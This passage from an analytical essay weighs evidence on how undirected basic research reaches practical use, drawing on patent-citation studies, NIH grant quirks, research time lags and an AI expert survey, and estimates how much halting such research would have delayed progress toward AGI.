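Later researchers used databases too large to classify by hand. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They counted the citations separating each patent from the nearest article, with a patent that cites an article directly counted as one step away. Of the articles that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents were connected back to an article. The usual distance was two to four steps. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was the furthest.

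This shows that undirected science and practical inventions are connected, but a connection through a chain of citations can be weak. If each citation has a one-in-three chance of marking something the later work really needed, there is only a one-in-27 chance that all three citations in a chain do. A patent may have many such chains, but counting them doesn't show what the inventor would have done without them. Many of AI's most important methods may also be missing from patents, because they appeared in papers or free software or remained company secrets.

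*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Li and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to establishing cause and effect by using a quirk in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications, but separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, fund them. An application's chances depend partly on which other applications its committee happens to review. Some areas of research therefore receive extra money that the quality of their applications does not explain, and the researchers could check whether more patents followed.

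They found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. (An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gave 3.1.) About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. In a separate study, Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat found that about 10 per cent of NIH grants produced a patent directly, while 30 per cent produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to do so.

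This is the best evidence here that research aimed at one goal can serve another, because it compares what happened with and without the funding. The closest parallel in AI is work on narrow products, such as the translation research that produced the Transformer. Research on one disease is much closer to producing a drug for another than a map of a fly's brain is to improving a language model. The result also depends on companies being ready to use the research, and the drug industry had such companies throughout the period, while AI has had them only recently.

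### Time lags

Some of these studies also measured how long research took to become useful. The TRACES figures in the table are interpolated from the share of events that had occurred by 10, 20 and 30 years before each innovation.

| Research | Typical time before use |
|---|---|
| Basic research directed at a weapons problem (Hindsight) | about 9 years |
| Undirected basic research used in weapons (Hindsight) | 20 years or more in some cases |
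| Mission-oriented research (TRACES) | about 15 years |
| Nonmission research (TRACES) | about 25 years |
| Research behind the care of newborn babies (Grant and colleagues) | about 17 years |

Individual cases can take far longer. Comroe tells how the clergyman Stephen Hales, who was mainly interested in how sap rises in trees, measured a horse's blood pressure in the 1720s by letting the blood rise up a glass tube about nine feet long. Riva-Rocci's blood pressure cuff came about 175 years later, and even then many doctors believed that high blood pressure helped a diseased kidney and should be left alone.

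The averages leave out research that nobody has used yet, so they make transfer look faster and more reliable than it is. The AI cases suggest that much of the delay comes from waiting for a need. Operating systems had used paging for about sixty years before it was applied to language models, but nobody had to fit thousands of language model requests into memory until the models had many users. Once the need arose, the transfer took a few years at most. Transfer within AI can be even quicker. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer a year after Google's translation researchers published it.

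Computing in general lies between these extremes. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) collects earlier reviews of the field, including histories in which university research often took more than a decade to lead to a large industry.

If ideas from outside AI typically take 17 to 25 years to reach the field, stopping undirected research in 1980 would have begun to hurt AI between 1997 and 2005, and most of the effects would have appeared by now. Stopping it in 2010 would have done little harm to today's models, except through faster routes such as better chips, because the typical effect would not appear until between 2027 and 2035. A discovery about the brain published in 2026 would likewise reach AI developers between 2043 and 2051. If the forecasts Alexander described are right, most such discoveries would come too late to affect when AGI arrives.

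This estimate is less reliable for a discovery that AI developers already know they need. If a neuroscientist published a learning rule that explained how people learn from so little data, companies could start testing it the same week.

### Asking AI researchers

Another approach is to ask AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and repeated most of the questions from a 2016 survey. Some respondents were asked how much less progress there would have been if half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade, with 500 people in place of every 1,000. Anyone who thought progress was proportional to effort would answer 50 per cent.

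In other versions of the question, respondents imagined half as much effort on training data, half as much funding for AI research, or half as much progress in algorithms. For hardware, they imagined that computing had become only 5 times cheaper over a decade, when it had actually become about 20 times cheaper. That is roughly half as many doublings in computing per dollar.

Converting a researcher's answer into a delay requires a further assumption about how much of the input came from undirected research. Suppose a researcher thinks that half as much algorithmic progress would have meant 40 per cent less progress in AI, and suppose a quarter of the algorithmic progress came from undirected research. Without that quarter, AI progress would have been about 20 per cent slower, if the effect is proportional. Ten years' progress would then have taken 12.5 years, a delay of two and a half years.

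All these numbers are invented, and the quarter is the hardest to replace with a real one. The survey questions are about halving an input, regardless of who supplied it, so the answers can't distinguish chips designed for video games from chips designed for AI. The respondents were also machine learning specialists, who know how much their own experiments depend on chips and data but may not know that a standard routine began in another field.

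AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to framing, so the organisers keep asking the same thing in several ways. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Because answers to two such similar questions differed by 69 years, researchers' estimates of how the past decade would have gone with half the data are unlikely to be precise.

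Citation counts also have gaps, so a stronger test would copy Azoulay's design. It would identify areas of mathematics or neuroscience that received extra money by chance, then check whether AI papers and software later drew on them more than on similar areas without the extra money.

### Undirected research beside today's AI industry

AI once relied heavily on products that other customers had paid for. In 2012 AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and later language models learned from the web, which began as a way for physicists to share documents. Few neural network researchers in 1980 or 2010 could have paid for anything comparable. Without the games industry, they might have waited years for affordable parallel chips.

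Spending has since shifted towards AI. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years, or up to $125 billion a year on average. The BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for new ways of mapping and recording brains, received about $321 million for 2025, nearly 400 times less. Even at the top of the Wellcome Trust's estimate, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about two months of Stargate's planned spending.

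These sums pay for different things. Most of Stargate's money would go on buildings, chips and electricity, and a discovery can be worth more than a building that cost more. But the comparison shows that AI developers no longer depend on other industries to make their chips affordable. Other fields now use software and chips developed for AI.

AI companies can also replace a missing idea faster now. Suppose that finding a substitute takes 200 person-years of work. A field of 50 people would need four years, while a field of 5,000 would need about two weeks if the work could be divided perfectly. The larger field would actually need longer than that, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but it would still finish much sooner than the smaller one. An outside idea that saved years in 1980 might therefore save only months today.

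AI systems shorten the search further. METR thinks progress at Anthropic has sped up, and a similar speedup would cut a two-year search to a little over one year. Scientists in other fields can use the same systems, so their research will speed up too. But AI companies usually have their newest models first and can run far more copies of them.

For these reasons, an extra piece of undirected research probably brings AGI forward by less now than it would have in 1980 or 2010. If all such research outside AI had stopped in 1980, AI might well be decades behind. A halt in 2010 might have delayed it by a few years, mainly by slowing progress in chips that phone and games companies were still paying for. A halt in 2020 would perhaps have delayed it by only months. No study has measured these delays, and they would be longer if companies are worse at replacing outside ideas than their size suggests.

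Undirected research could become more important again if language models stopped improving and more chips and data could not fix the problem. If the models lacked something like the brain's ability to learn from few examples, thousands of engineers improving the same kind of model might be slower to find it than a small group working on something else. A shortage of money or electricity for larger training runs would also make undirected research more important, because developers would have to rely more on new ideas.

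AI systems could also make old research more valuable by searching it for neglected methods like Schulz's. Undirected research from decades ago would then bring AGI closer all at once, although a company trying to build AGI would probably pay for the search.
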